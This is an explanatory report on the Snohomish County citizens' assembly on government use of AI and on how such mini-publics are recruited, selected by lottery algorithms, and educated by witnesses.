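Sources differ on the assembly's size. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an online event notice from the think tank New America, give 40 members, while KNKX and Sanford give 29. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* explains that the organisers selected 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 took part in the final recommendations. New America's figure of more than 1,000 hours of collective work fits the smaller number,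 because 29 people at about 40 hours each makes 1,160 hours.

Eleven of the people selected, more than a quarter, had dropped out by the vote, most of them before the first session. If they were mainly shift workers or parents of small children, the group that voted was less representative of the county than the group the software selected.

Members received $500 each, and the organisers provided childcare. For about 40 hours, that is about $12.50 an hour, which is below Washington's minimum wage, though speaking at a council meeting is unpaid. Mackey Guenther, one of the eight facilitators, used to collect public feedback on planning for the nearby city of Edmonds. In Guenther's experience, retired homeowners dominate such consultations and young working families stay away. Many of the assembly's members had never taken part in local government. They included a police officer in training,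 a retired engineer, a social worker, a teacher and a software engineer, and some did not know what a large language model was when they joined.

### What members heard, and whom they did not hear

The assembly met on a university campus in Everett over three weekends between early May and 7 June. The first weekend was mostly for learning. Experts gave presentations and took questions, and a reporter from the ChatGPT series described what the chat logs had shown. The speakers also included academics in technology and law, a city councillor who works for Dell Technologies, the chief executive of the public procurement company Civic Marketplace, and a former prime minister of Norway who was in town at the time.

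Whoever picks the speakers decides which problems members will hear about from someone who knows them well. Here the organisers assembled the programme, and at least two speakers worked for companies that do business with governments. None of the speakers named in press coverage came from a union or an environmental group, although the full list was longer. Members still seem to have questioned the speakers sharply. Al Hleileh of Civic Marketplace recalled that they asked what happens to residents' data when a vendor is sold, and whether people would ever know that an algorithm had influenced a decision about their permit or benefit. His account is flattering, and his company sponsored Barrett and Greene's article, but the questions match what the group later recommended.

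Members then split into small groups to study a list of AI tools that the county was already using. The list included Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, speech software for training employees, Oracle's system for managing resources, and Cora, which helps 911 operators work out what to ask a caller. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using all this. Moralez said the county had made many decisions without any input from residents.

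No county employee spoke to the assembly. Several members asked why they could not hear from the people they were writing policy for. Nehring had recommended sending staff from the IT department, but the decision was up to the county executive, who runs the departments and is elected separately from the council. The executive's communications director said they had kept staff away "in order to protect the independence of the process".

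The worry is reasonable, because employees who chose a tool have a motive to defend it, and residents may defer to them. But it applies equally to people from technology companies, who did speak. Excluding staff also deprived the members of information that nobody else could easily supply, such as how often operators ignore Cora's suggestions. Mead admitted that most elected officials, including Mead, do not have "even close to an idea" of how government uses AI. Staff could have answered factual questions in an open session and then left the room, roughly as expert witnesses do in court.

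### From role-play to draft rules

On the second weekend, members began to turn their opinions into proposals. In an exercise called "civic theatre", they acted out imagined situations. In one, a caller reported a heart attack to an AI phone system that failed to detect how serious it was. In another, a resident confronted an elected official about data centres at a tense public meeting. Milka Pantelic, who led the exercise, wanted people to understand each other's perspectives and to see that their own experience counted even if they knew nothing about AI.

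The heart-attack scene prepared members imperfectly for writing policy, because they acted out the failure of a system the county does not have. In Snohomish County, humans answer every 911 call, and Cora only advises them. KNKX reports that people soon agreed that they never wanted to talk to a robot. They may well have thought so before they arrived, and some had worried since the first weekend that AI would replace operators altogether.

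Civic Genius gave members no template for recommendations. Members first wrote down their ideas alone and discussed them with one other person, since not everyone is ready to speak in a large group. They then worked at tables whose members kept changing, and posted drafts on the walls, where others added comments on sticky notes. Separate groups came up with similar ideas, which Youngblood took as an encouraging sign that the ideas would have broad appeal. That may be right, but the groups had also listened to the same speakers, which could explain the similarity.

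Members disagreed about the use of AI for emails. Some wanted employees to disclose that they had used AI to answer a resident, and others wanted to restrict its use for emails entirely. One group also proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, but other members thought the limit should be closer to 5%.

Neither figure means much until someone defines an error. Suppose a 911 centre takes 100,000 calls a year, of which 1,000 are cardiac arrests. Software that never suggests a cardiac arrest but classifies every other call correctly has an error rate of 1%, so it meets both limits despite missing every cardiac arrest. A second program that catches all 1,000 cardiac arrests but also raises 6,000 false alarms has an error rate of 6%. It is clearly better, because its mistakes only make operators ask some unnecessary questions, yet it fails the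 stricter limit.

Hleileh remembered members asking in the first weekend whether AI systems could be "wrong specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate", which is the right question here. The recommendation on audits eventually passed with more than 95% of the vote. It calls for audits of accuracy, reliability, efficiency and transparency, and how often they happen depends on how risky the county judges each system to be. The recommendation contains no percentage and leaves the hard part, deciding which errors are tolerable, to whoever carries out the audits.

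### The vote

On the last day, members edited the wording of their proposals and then voted anonymously on their phones for several hours. A large screen showed the count as votes came in, so those who voted later could see how the vote was going. A recommendation needed at least 80% to pass.

Thirty-five passed, out of more than 50. Among other things, they ask the county to:

- make sure that humans always take the final decision
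- tell residents at once, in plain language or with an obvious banner, when they are dealing with an AI communication system
- have an employee check by hand any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident, and offer a way to appeal
- disclose when staff use AI to answer emails
- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks
- set up a "human oversight board" of technical experts, community members and county employees.

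The third of these would have helped the welfare applicant in the Dutch scenario, whose complaint had no effect because nobody was required to check the software's result. The oversight board was meant to classify systems by risk, plan the audits and deal with problems that arise after the assembly ends.

The best-known proposal to fail was that AI should help county employees with their work but never replace a whole department or type of job. It received 79% of the vote, according to KNKX. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. Even Rhodes, who was hostile to AI, said the county could hardly justify keeping every employee while also paying for a system that did their jobs.

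The threshold therefore decided what the assembly officially thought about replacing staff, which may have been the most consequential question in front of it. In a small group, a rule of this kind gives a few people a veto:

| Members voting | Votes needed for a simple majority | For two thirds | For 80% | "No" votes that block a proposal at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 5 |
| 29 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 6 |
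| 40 | 21 | 27 | 32 | 9 |

Organisers have good reasons to set a high threshold for approval. It pushes members to rewrite a proposal until doubters can accept it, and a council will find it harder to dismiss a recommendation that 24 of 29 very different people support. With a simple majority, 15 members could speak for a county of 870,000.

But an 80% rule favours the side that opposes a restriction. When a restriction on the county fails, the county stays free to do as it likes, so six members who would allow it to replace a whole department outweigh 23 who would not. The rule also favours proposals that are hard to object to. One proposal with more than 95% support was for the county to "consider the current and future budget implications", which it would presumably do anyway. Ireland's national Citizens' Assembly decided by ordinary majority. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to make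 abortion available without restriction as to reasons, a recommendation that would have failed under Snohomish County's rule. Voters removed the constitutional ban the following year by 66% to 34%.

Civic Genius softened the effect of the 80% threshold by including proposals with between 50% and 80% support in the final report, under the label "broad support". KNKX reports several dozen of these, which is hard to reconcile with Sanford's total of just over 50 proposals. The council can read that 79% of members wanted a limit on replacing staff, but it doesn't have to treat that limit as an assembly recommendation.

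### What the council has done since

Members were due to present the report to the council on 8 July 2026. The following week, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had acknowledged the work. As of early December 2026, the council does not appear to have voted on the recommendations, although a committee could have taken up some of them without press coverage. Nehring, Mead and Youngblood were all on the programme of New America's online event on 2 November. The event notice describes the 35 recommendations but does not mention any that the council had adopted.

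Five months is a short time for a county to write an ordinance, and the plan always included public hearings first. Mead had expected from the start that the council would adopt some recommendations but probably not all, and said it would be "a disappointment" if it acted on none of them. Youngblood thought them "pretty implementable" because none required a new department. But several depend on how employees do their daily work, and those employees answer to the executive who kept them away from the assembly. An oversight board would also need somebody to appoint its members and pay for its audits.

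The council owes the members a reply. The Everett Herald's editorial, published before the assembly met, said to expect the council to say which proposals it would carry out, which it would not, and why. The National Civic League promised only that the council would formally receive the recommendations. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* states most firmly that the council had agreed in advance to respond, but the German campaign group wrote the article with the help of AI, so it adds little evidence. None of these sources gives a deadline for the reply.

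That puts the assembly at "consult" or "involve" on IAP2's spectrum, depending on how fully the council explains itself. Arnstein would probably have called it placation. Mead remarked that the members probably knew more about AI than any of the councillors who would vote on their proposals. Some members left unsure whether the council would take them seriously. An independent evaluation may reveal more about the process, though FIDE North America, which is carrying it out, also advised on the design and is partly assessing its own advice.

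### Other designs: Switzerland and Ireland

Youngblood knew of no earlier civic assembly on AI, but Europeans had already held similar ones. In November 2025 an assembly of 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland, accompanied by a survey of 734 people, produced 20 proposals on AI. A random sample of 734 measures how common an opinion is to within about 4 percentage points, whereas 29 people, even if perfectly chosen, could be off by 18. The Snohomish recommendations are therefore better understood as what a varied group of residents concluded after 40 hours of work than as a good representative look at how people feel about AI, as Youngblood called them. The county would need a survey to learn how many other residents agree.

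In Ireland, a citizens' jury of 24 people considered AI in health care in 2024. A jury on a single field can be more specific than an assembly whose rules have to cover translation, licence-plate cameras and 911 calls. A single maximum error rate makes little sense for all of a county's software, but jury members could reasonably set one for a program that reads a particular kind of scan, once they had decided how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm.

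Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI has also called for a national citizens' assembly on the subject. The resolution that set up Ireland's Citizens' Assembly in 2016 committed the government to respond in parliament to each recommendation, though it could reject any of them. If parliament followed that precedent, members of an AI assembly would have a firmer claim to an answer than Snohomish County's members had. They would have no more say over the remit, because the 2016 resolution also fixed the assembly's topics in advance.

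## How are participants recruited, and how much bias does that remove?

Organisers can let anyone interested join a process, seek out the people whom a technology affects, or invite people by lottery.

An open invitation is the cheapest way to recruit participants, but it has the same self-selection bias as a comment round. Drawing lots among the people who sign up does not remove that bias, because they have all volunteered. In May 2022, Lisbon drew the 50 members of its first citizens' council by lot from residents who had registered on the city's website. Falanga, in *What democratic legitimacy?*, reports that the members were fairly similar to one another, that few came from minority groups, and that they already had a strong sense that they could influence politics. The city added invitation letters the following year.

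In targeted outreach, organisers go to the people they want to hear from, for example through a tenants' union or a benefits office. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) expect a well-run process designed for immigrants or young people to include more of them than a general lottery would. But organisers depend on go-betweens, who often suggest people they already know. Organisers also learn little about what everyone else thinks.

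Most citizens' assemblies use a two-stage lottery. The organisers send invitations to a large random sample of the population, as Snohomish County did. They then draw members from those who volunteer, using quotas that set a minimum and maximum number of seats for groups such as women, under-25s or people without a degree.

Germany's municipalities keep the population registers, so organisers of a national assembly have to choose municipalities before they can invite residents. The Citizens' Assembly for Democracy's *How sortition works* explains how organisers filled 160 seats in 2019. They divided the seats among the 16 states, sorted each state's municipalities into five classes by size, drew municipalities at random within each class, and asked the registration offices for the names of randomly chosen residents. If a small municipality would have had to supply more than 2% of its residents,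 they drew another one as well, so that a family or a circle of friends could not end up representing a whole state. Some municipalities never sent names, so invitations went to 4,362 people in 76 municipalities instead of the planned 5,333. Most research on selection algorithms starts from the volunteers, but *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) deals with how to choose the municipalities.

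Quotas reproduce whatever distribution the organisers choose, which may not match the population's. The German organisers allocated seats according to each state's votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, where small states are overrepresented. Bremen, with fewer than 700,000 people, was due 7 seats, and North Rhine-Westphalia, with about 18 million, was due 14. That gave Bremen about thirteen times as many seats per resident.

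### How many accept, and how many turn up

Very few people accept invitations to join mini-publics. Spada and Peixoto examined an OECD database of mini-publics in which 343 cases, about half the total, report an acceptance rate. The median rate is 4%. Nine in ten of these cases have rates below 11%, and only four cases have rates above 40%. The German organisers planned for 3%.

Acceptance rates are hard to compare because organisers count different things. For the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, held in the UK in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people. Of these, 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool of volunteers, so the acceptance rate was 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted.

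Some people selected for a seat never take it up. About 70% of those selected for Belgium's G1000 in 2011 turned up, as did about half of those selected for the Dutch Civic Forum in 2006. Snohomish County lost 11 of its 40 members. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared drop-outs across 22 Canadian and 3 American assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in insecure housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. This is unsurprising, since people with little money find it harder to cope with a cancelled babysitter or a changed shift. Many of these people have seats only because of the quotas, so drop-outs undo part of what the quotas achieved.

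### What quotas can repair

Suppose organisers want 40 members for an assembly on AI. They write to 10,000 people, half of whom are graduates, the same share as in the population. Graduates accept three times as often as non-graduates.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 6% | 2% |
| Volunteers | 300 | 100 |
| Seats after a plain draw of 40 | 30 | 10 |
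| Seats under quotas | 20 | 20 |

Under quotas, a graduate who volunteers has about a 7% chance of a seat (20 in 300), while a non-graduate who volunteers has a 20% chance (20 in 100). These unequal odds offset the difference in volunteering rates, so in each group, 20 of the 5,000 people who received a letter get a seat.

Now suppose that half the population is worried about AI, among graduates and non-graduates alike, and that worried people accept invitations twice as often as others. Two thirds of the volunteers in each group are then worried. The quotas control the number of graduates but not the number of worried people, who fill about 27 of the 40 seats instead of 20. Comparing the members with the census would not reveal this bias.

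Organisers could ask on the reply form how worried people are and set a quota for it. Many already do something similar with political opinion. Assos and colleagues give the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. But a quota needs a reliable figure for how common the trait is in the whole population, and quotas can't cover every trait. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues note in *Fair Enough?*, a study of Luxembourg's climate assembly, that participants tend to be more engaged with politics or the issue than the public is. Organisers would struggle to fill half the seats with people who don't care about the subject, because those people are unlikely to answer the invitation.

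Chance adds a separate error, even if everyone accepts. In 95% of random draws of 40 people, the share who are worried would be within about 15 percentage points of the true share, or between 14 and 26 members when the right number is 20. The two errors can add up. In a few draws out of a hundred from the skewed pool, worried people would fill at least 32 seats, enough to pass any proposal on their own under an 80% rule like Snohomish County's.

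A larger assembly reduces random error but not recruitment bias. With 400 members, the random error falls to about 5 percentage points, and worried people still fill two thirds of the seats.

Without a working quota on education, a council can end up much more educated than the city's residents, as Lisbon's did. By 2024 the city was sending letters as well as taking sign-ups, and 35 of the 50 members had received a letter. According to the official evaluation, *Relatório de Avaliação Terceira Edição do Conselho de Cidadãos de Lisboa* (Duarte, Fernandes and Pereira, 2024), 45 members had a university degree, compared with 41.2% of residents, and seven had doctorates. Only one member had nine years of schooling or less, compared with 37% of residents. The members were not all well off, as 15 said they found it hard or very hard to live on their income.

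Sources disagree about whether the draw was stratified. Duarte and colleagues say it was stratified by gender, age, location, ethnic origin and socio-economic level. A working paper on the same assembly, *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*, describes a process "without stratified selection or reserved seats", whose participants more often had white-collar jobs. The city may have balanced the group on some traits, but it cannot have enforced a proportional quota on education, which would have allowed about 21 graduates.

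### How software draws the members

With a single quota, staff could draw names from two hats, one for each group. A medium-sized assembly typically has 20 to 30 quotas, and it can be hard even for a computer to find out whether any group of volunteers satisfies them all. Older programs added people one at a time until the quotas were met, without controlling each volunteer's chance of being selected.

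Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, proposed to correct for each person's chance of accepting an invitation. Their algorithm gives every volunteer a weight of 1 divided by that chance, so that someone of a kind that rarely accepts counts for more. A volunteer's probability of getting a seat is:

number of seats × own weight ÷ sum of all volunteers' weights

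In the example, a graduate's weight is 1/0.06, or 16.7, and a non-graduate's is 1/0.02, or 50. The weights of all 400 volunteers add up to 10,000. A graduate volunteer's chance of getting a seat is therefore 40 × 16.7 ÷ 10,000, or about 6.7%, and a non-graduate's is 20%. The quotas produced the same chances, but this method also works for combinations of traits, such as young women without a degree, which separate quotas on age, sex and education can miss.

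It could even correct for worry about AI. Worried graduates accept at 8% and other graduates at 4%, so the others would get twice the weight, as would non-graduates who aren't worried. The panel would again have 20 worried members on average. But nobody observes people's chances of accepting. Organisers have data only on people who volunteered, so Flanigan and colleagues compared the volunteers with respondents to a general population survey to infer who is less likely to accept. That works only for traits recorded in both the reply form and the survey.

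The method also needs a lot of letters. Flanigan and colleagues prove that the quotas hold within a margin that shrinks as the organisers send more letters per seat. With 10,000 letters, 40 seats and a lowest acceptance rate of 2%, the margin is about 45% plus one seat, which guarantees only that the panel will have between 10 and 30 graduates. But in their test on data from a real assembly, the panels were close to proportional.

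Leximin, a method that Flanigan and other researchers published in 2021, starts from the volunteers instead. It picks the lottery that satisfies the quotas and makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then does the same for the next-lowest chance, and so on. It doesn't require an estimate of who accepts an invitation, which is probably one reason organisers adopted it. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports that Leximin and related methods are now widely used.

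Leximin is vulnerable to volunteers who lie about their traits. In the example, a graduate who claims to have no degree roughly triples their chance of a seat under any method that enforces the quotas. With many quotas, the gain can be much larger. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain that Leximin raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. A volunteer who correctly guesses which combination of traits is scarce can secure a seat by claiming to have it. The opposite rule, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which discourages lying but often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

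Baharav and Flanigan's compromise, Goldilocks, looks for the lottery that makes this sum as small as possible:

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

In the example, the highest chance (20%) is 2 times the average (10%), and the average is 1.5 times the lowest (6.7%), so the sum is 3.5. With only one quota, the lottery can't be improved, but with 20 or 30 there are many possible lotteries to choose from. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks nearly matched Leximin on the lowest chance and Minimax on the highest. Goldilocks also limits what volunteers can gain by lying about themselves if the pool contains many volunteers of each kind, so recruiting more volunteers helps protect against lying. Organisers can also check claims about age or education, but they can hardly check claims about opinions.

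Lotteries of this kind can be held in public. The organisers publish a numbered list of, say, 1,000 possible panels, with names replaced by codes, and draw one number live to choose the panel. A volunteer whose code appears on 67 of the panels can see that they had a 6.7% chance of being selected.

De Azevedo and Gölz object that existing implementations of Leximin and Goldilocks choose among only a small number of panels, so certain volunteers are almost always selected together or not at all. Their algorithm gives every panel that satisfies the quotas the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing 40 names from a hat, throwing them back if they break a quota, and repeating until a draw fits, which would take far too long in practice. The algorithm handled 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels tended to contain more varied combinations of traits than those from the older methods,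 though volunteers' individual chances of selection were less equal. The researchers found the idea simple to explain to practitioners and politicians, which matters if volunteers who aren't selected are to believe that the draw was fair.

Drop-outs need a separate remedy. If 10% of the graduates and 30% of the non-graduates in the example fail to turn up, the panel of 20 and 20 shrinks to 18 and 14. Some organisers pay a complete second panel to attend the first day, and others add a few seats for groups they expect to lose members. Assos and colleagues use past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of drop-outs, and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. On real data, this method restored the balance better than the usual methods and needed fewer alternates.

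Assos and colleagues assume that members drop out independently. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) point out that bad weather or a communication failure can keep many members away at once, and that Assos and colleagues' method often guarantees some volunteers a place. Their own method chooses a panel to withstand the worst pattern of drop-outs within a margin of error set by the organisers, and keeps each volunteer's chance of selection between a minimum and a maximum. In their tests, preparing for too much error usually gave worse results than preparing for too little.

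| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by acceptance (Flanigan and colleagues) | Nearly equal chances for everyone in the population, and quotas within a margin | Everyone might accept, there are enough letters, and the estimated chances are right |
| Leximin | The best possible chance for the unluckiest volunteer | Volunteers describe themselves truthfully |
| Goldilocks (Baharav and Flanigan) | Limits on very low and very high chances, and so on the gain from lying | The pool has many volunteers of each kind |
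| Equal chance for every valid panel (de Azevedo and Gölz) | As much randomness as the quotas allow | The quotas are few enough to compute |
| Choosing alternates (Assos and colleagues) | Close to the smallest expected breach of the quotas after drop-outs | Drop-out chances are roughly right, and members drop out independently |

Leximin, Goldilocks and the equal-chance method do not account for people who never volunteered. An organiser who uses one of them can run a draw that is fair to the volunteers and still end up with 27 worried members out of 40.

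### Can better letters or pay widen the pool?

If bias comes from who accepts the invitation, organisers might do better to change who accepts than to correct for the bias afterwards. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues tested whether the wording of the invitation letter affects who accepts. In 2023 the Austrian government held a one-day assembly in each of the nine provinces on lessons from the pandemic. The national statistics office sent 14,999 people one of three letters at random. The standard letter asked for ideas and solutions, another asked for experiences and problems, and the "voice" letter stressed that views differ and that people who are seldom heard should have a say.

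The voice letter raised acceptance by about 17% relative to the standard one, which would turn a rate of 4% into about 4.7%. It costs nothing, so organisers should probably use it, but about 95% of the people invited would still not accept. Asking for experiences made almost no difference.

The researchers had expected the voice letter to work best on people without the Matura, the exam that qualifies Austrians for university. They report that it slightly lowered acceptance in this group and strongly raised it among the better educated. The decrease is only weakly significant, and their regression seems to leave out the general effect of education. Whichever letter they received, people with the Matura had about 2.4 times the odds of accepting compared with people without it, so the estimates may mix that difference with the effect of the wording. Either way, the results show no sign that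 the voice letter narrowed the education gap.

Bechtold and colleagues also measured how far people feel in control of their own lives, which no quota covers. On a five-point scale, participants averaged 3.95 and the general public 3.50. Participants who had received the voice letter scored 0.13 to 0.18 points lower than those who had received the standard one, so most of the gap with the public remained. Age may explain some of this gap, since the survey of the public was aimed at people under 60 and the assemblies had no such limit. Feeling in control could well matter for decisions about algorithms, because someone who expects to be able to argue with an official may worry less about an automated refusal than someone who doesn't.

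Practitioners often suggest higher pay. Lisbon's members were unpaid volunteers, with free meals and transport on request. Pay and childcare should help people who would like to come but can't afford to, and they may also reduce drop-outs. Spada and Peixoto cite a study by the political scientist Vincent Jacquet that found six reasons for refusing: people concentrate on their private lives, feel incompetent in politics, avoid public meetings, have other commitments, feel alienated from politics, or doubt that the assembly will have any effect. A fee directly addresses perhaps one of these. Spada and Peixoto add that nobody has established how much pay raises acceptance, or whether it introduces its own biases.

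Another proposal is to hold assemblies regularly, so that people recognise the invitation and believe it matters. Practitioners point to acceptance rates above 10% in Ireland and Belgium. Spada and Peixoto reply that the OECD's data show 10% and 7.5% for two Irish assemblies and 3% for a Belgian one, while Georgia and the Italian city of Bologna, with almost no experience of assemblies, reached 44% and 17.5%. These few cases differ in topic, length and method of counting, so they cannot show whether regular assemblies raise acceptance rates. Even making attendance compulsory might not remove the bias, since American juries still tend to have too many white, older and educated members although attendance is a legal duty.

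### Can forty people represent a population?

Spada and Peixoto support mini-publics but argue that organisers should stop justifying them as representative of the population. The median mini-public in the OECD's database has 40 members, and only six have more than 800. Robert Dahl, a political scientist who proposed such bodies decades ago, imagined about 1,000 members. The population lists that organisers draw from are also incomplete. Electoral registers, for example, can omit immigrants, homeless people and anyone who has not registered to vote.

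Their least familiar argument is that members' opinions stop being independent once they talk to each other, and one persuasive person or a bad-tempered discussion at one table can shift the whole group. An assembly of 40 people is then more like one result than 40. To learn what the public would conclude after deliberating, organisers would have to run several assemblies on the same question, without contact between them, and compare the results. This is feasible for deliberative polls, whose survey results can be averaged, but there is no obvious way to average written recommendations like those of Snohomish County's assembly.

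Quotas can't fully make up for an assembly's small size, though supporters often say they do. They prevent freak results, such as a panel with no women, but a small panel can't include every combination of traits. With five age groups, five income groups, five levels of education, five regions and two sexes, there are 1,250 combinations, so an assembly would need at least 1,250 members to have one of each. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, suggest measuring how similar people are overall and giving seats to every large cluster of similar people. Their guarantee assumes that everyone chosen agrees to serve, but in practice some people decline.

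Some practitioners rely on a high voting threshold to guard against recruitment bias. If 80% of the members support a proposal, even an error of 30 points would leave half the public in favour. Spada and Peixoto answer that missing people affect the discussion as well as the count. If the people who refused the invitation would have brought an argument that persuaded everyone to choose option B, then without them the assembly may choose option A with 95% of the vote, and a high threshold would not reveal the problem.

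A more modest defence is that assemblies are more inclusive than open meetings. Spada and Peixoto agree that a typical mini-public is more diverse than a traditional consultation, but they object that assemblies spend far more on recruitment, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, and that an open process with the same budget might do as well. The one study they know of that compared random and open invitations in otherwise similar processes found little difference. In an earlier post, reprinted in DemocracySpot's *New publication*, they add that the good discussions assemblies are known for come from small groups and skilled facilitators, which open meetings could also have.

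Forty people are too few to establish statistically that "the public has decided." But a discussion can work without exact proportions as long as someone in the room holds each important view, and 40 is a decent number for that. If 10% of the population holds a view and its holders accept invitations as often as others, the chance that none of them gets a seat is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. This estimate depends on equal acceptance rates, though, and people who hold a view because they have given up on politics may well be missing altogether.

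Spada and Peixoto would keep the lottery for a different reason, which is that organised groups can't easily capture it. In 2009 the White House let anyone submit questions for President Obama and vote on them. More than 92,000 people posted questions, which drew 3.6 million votes. After a campaign by a group that wanted to legalise marijuana, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget were about legalisation. An organised group can fill an open website or a public meeting, but it can't arrange for its members to receive invitations sent at random. For decisions on AI, where companies can afford to send people to any open event, this seems the best argument for lotteries, and it doesn't depend on how closely 40 people resemble the population.

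### Extra seats for the people an algorithm affects

A proportional assembly can leave out the people who know most about an algorithm. Suppose a county uses software to screen applications for a benefit that 2% of residents claim. A perfectly random panel of 40 has a 45% chance of including no claimants, and the real chance is probably higher because claimants probably accept invitations less often and drop out more. A panel without claimants would discuss wrongful refusals without anyone who had received one.

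Spada and Peixoto recommend reserving seats for a group that an earlier process has visibly failed to include. In their example, a planning process for one Vancouver neighbourhood had failed to recruit renters, and the Canadian organisation Mass LBP then ran an assembly there in 2014 with seats reserved for them. An agency that uses an algorithm often has a list of everyone whose case the software has handled, so it could hold a separate lottery among them without needing an advocacy group to suggest names. An independent body should probably sign the invitation letter, since people may hesitate to criticise an office that controls their income.

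Someone has to decide who counts as affected. Claimants are an obvious group, but so might be the caseworkers who have to use the software and the people who never applied because they expected a refusal. That last group is not on any list. Each choice shifts the result, so the commissioning body can tilt the panel while appearing generous. Spada and Peixoto also cite an experiment in which even a slight skew in membership made the public see an assembly as less legitimate, so organisers would have to explain the extra seats openly.

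The number of reserved seats matters most when the assembly votes. Under Snohomish County's 80% rule, eight claimants on a panel of 40 could argue their case but would need an ally to block a recommendation, while ten could block it alone. A county might reasonably want either arrangement, but it should decide deliberately whether to give claimants that power.

It should also publish the claimants' votes separately. If 31 of 40 members support keeping the software, they could be 28 of the 30 ordinary members and only 3 of the 10 claimants. A council that saw only the total could take it for broad approval and miss that most of the claimants, whose applications the software screens, want it gone.

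## What does the education stage do, and can it bias the result?

Most people chosen by lottery for a mini-public know little about its subject, so organisers teach them before asking what they think. In this learning phase, members read briefing material and question witnesses. Organisers choose most of what members read and hear, which gives them a good opportunity to influence members' conclusions.

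### How a learning phase works

Organisers usually start by setting up an advisory group with people from opposing sides of the issue. The group checks the briefing papers for balance and proposes witnesses. The witnesses give short talks and take questions, and members then discuss at small tables what they have heard.

*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) describes the education stage of three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms, which researchers ran in Scotland in the autumn and winter of 2013–14. The 47 jurors came from three towns. One town had a wind farm nearby, another had a proposed wind farm, and the third had neither. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart. On the first Saturday, five witnesses gave talks of 10 to 15 minutes and answered questions. One explained the background "rather as a teacher might", two argued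 for wind farms and two argued against. Jurors took home a handbook, and witnesses answered remaining questions by email. On the second Saturday, the jurors deliberated without the witnesses, but two of the organisers stayed as "information officers" who could look up what was in the handbook or what a witness had said.

Separating the neutral expert from the advocates lets jurors learn the basic facts before anyone tries to persuade them. This requires an expert whom both sides accept as neutral. The Scottish jurors found theirs helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted his neutrality. Unlike the advocates, he spoke without an opponent, and one complaint was that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". A slanted background talk could do more damage than a slanted talk by an advocate, because jurors have less reason to distrust it. Two background speakers, or a written reply from each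 side, would reduce that risk.

Roberts and colleagues rank five ways to choose witnesses by how much say the members get. Members have the least say when the commissioning body recommends the witnesses. The other options are for the advisory group to recommend them, or for members to set the criteria, pick from a list, or name the people they want. Two juries on nuclear power and waste in South Australia in 2016 gave jurors quite a lot of say. The first, with 50 jurors, chose speakers from a list of 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. The second, with 350 jurors, chose from 200 candidates, 40 of whom the jurors had added.

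### Where bias can enter

The county considering an AI tool for its emergency-call centre could bias a jury in at least five ways, even if every statement in its briefing paper were true.

| Source of bias | What it could look like | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The paper introduces the tool as a way to save lives and puts its error rates in an appendix | Critics in the advisory group edit the paper before members see it |
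| Choice of witnesses | Two speakers come from software companies and none from the operators' union | Members choose or add witnesses after the first day |
| Order | The vendor speaks first, and members spend the day discussing the vendor's claims | Opposing witnesses share a session, or separate groups hear them in a different order |
| Omitted options | The paper compares two AI products but leaves out hiring more operators | The paper includes buying nothing, and members can ask for evidence on other options |
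| Deference to experts | Members let an engineer decide how many missed cardiac arrests are tolerable | Members practise questioning evidence, write questions together and hear experts disagree |

Inviting speakers from different sectors does not guarantee a range of views. At a citizens' summit on climate change that fed into the British environment ministry's work in 2007, the five speakers represented government, business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia. None of them presented an opposing argument, and the government's speaker had 20 minutes while the others had five each. An advisory group also has little power over options that the remit has already excluded. In Snohomish County, the remit excluded data centres.

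Even organisers who want a balanced set of witnesses have trouble finding one. The Scottish organisers approached 25 people to find seven witnesses for the three juries, and they used a member of the advisory group as one of the seven because they could find nobody else. All seven were men, although the organisers had invited several women. Organisers of a Canadian jury on electricity approached 34 people, also to find seven. Witnesses got no fee in either project, or in the others that Roberts and colleagues reviewed. People are more likely to give up a Saturday if they feel strongly about the issue or if an employer wants them there. For a jury on AI, a company representative is therefore probably easier to find than an independent engineer.

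Paying independent witnesses might help. Five of the seven Scottish witnesses thought payment was inappropriate or unnecessary, and one said that being paid "compromises your position". That objection seems weak when some of the other witnesses already earn a salary from the industry, since a modest fee on equal terms would compromise an academic less than such a salary would.

The Scottish advisory group also decided not to invite residents to describe living near a wind farm. At least half of the witnesses thought such testimony would have improved the sessions, though others said members of the public were not qualified to give evidence. For decisions about algorithms, leaving out the people affected would be a serious gap. Someone whose benefit was wrongly refused can explain what it took to get the mistake corrected, which the software's designer probably doesn't know. If the lottery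 selects no claimants, one can still appear as a witness.

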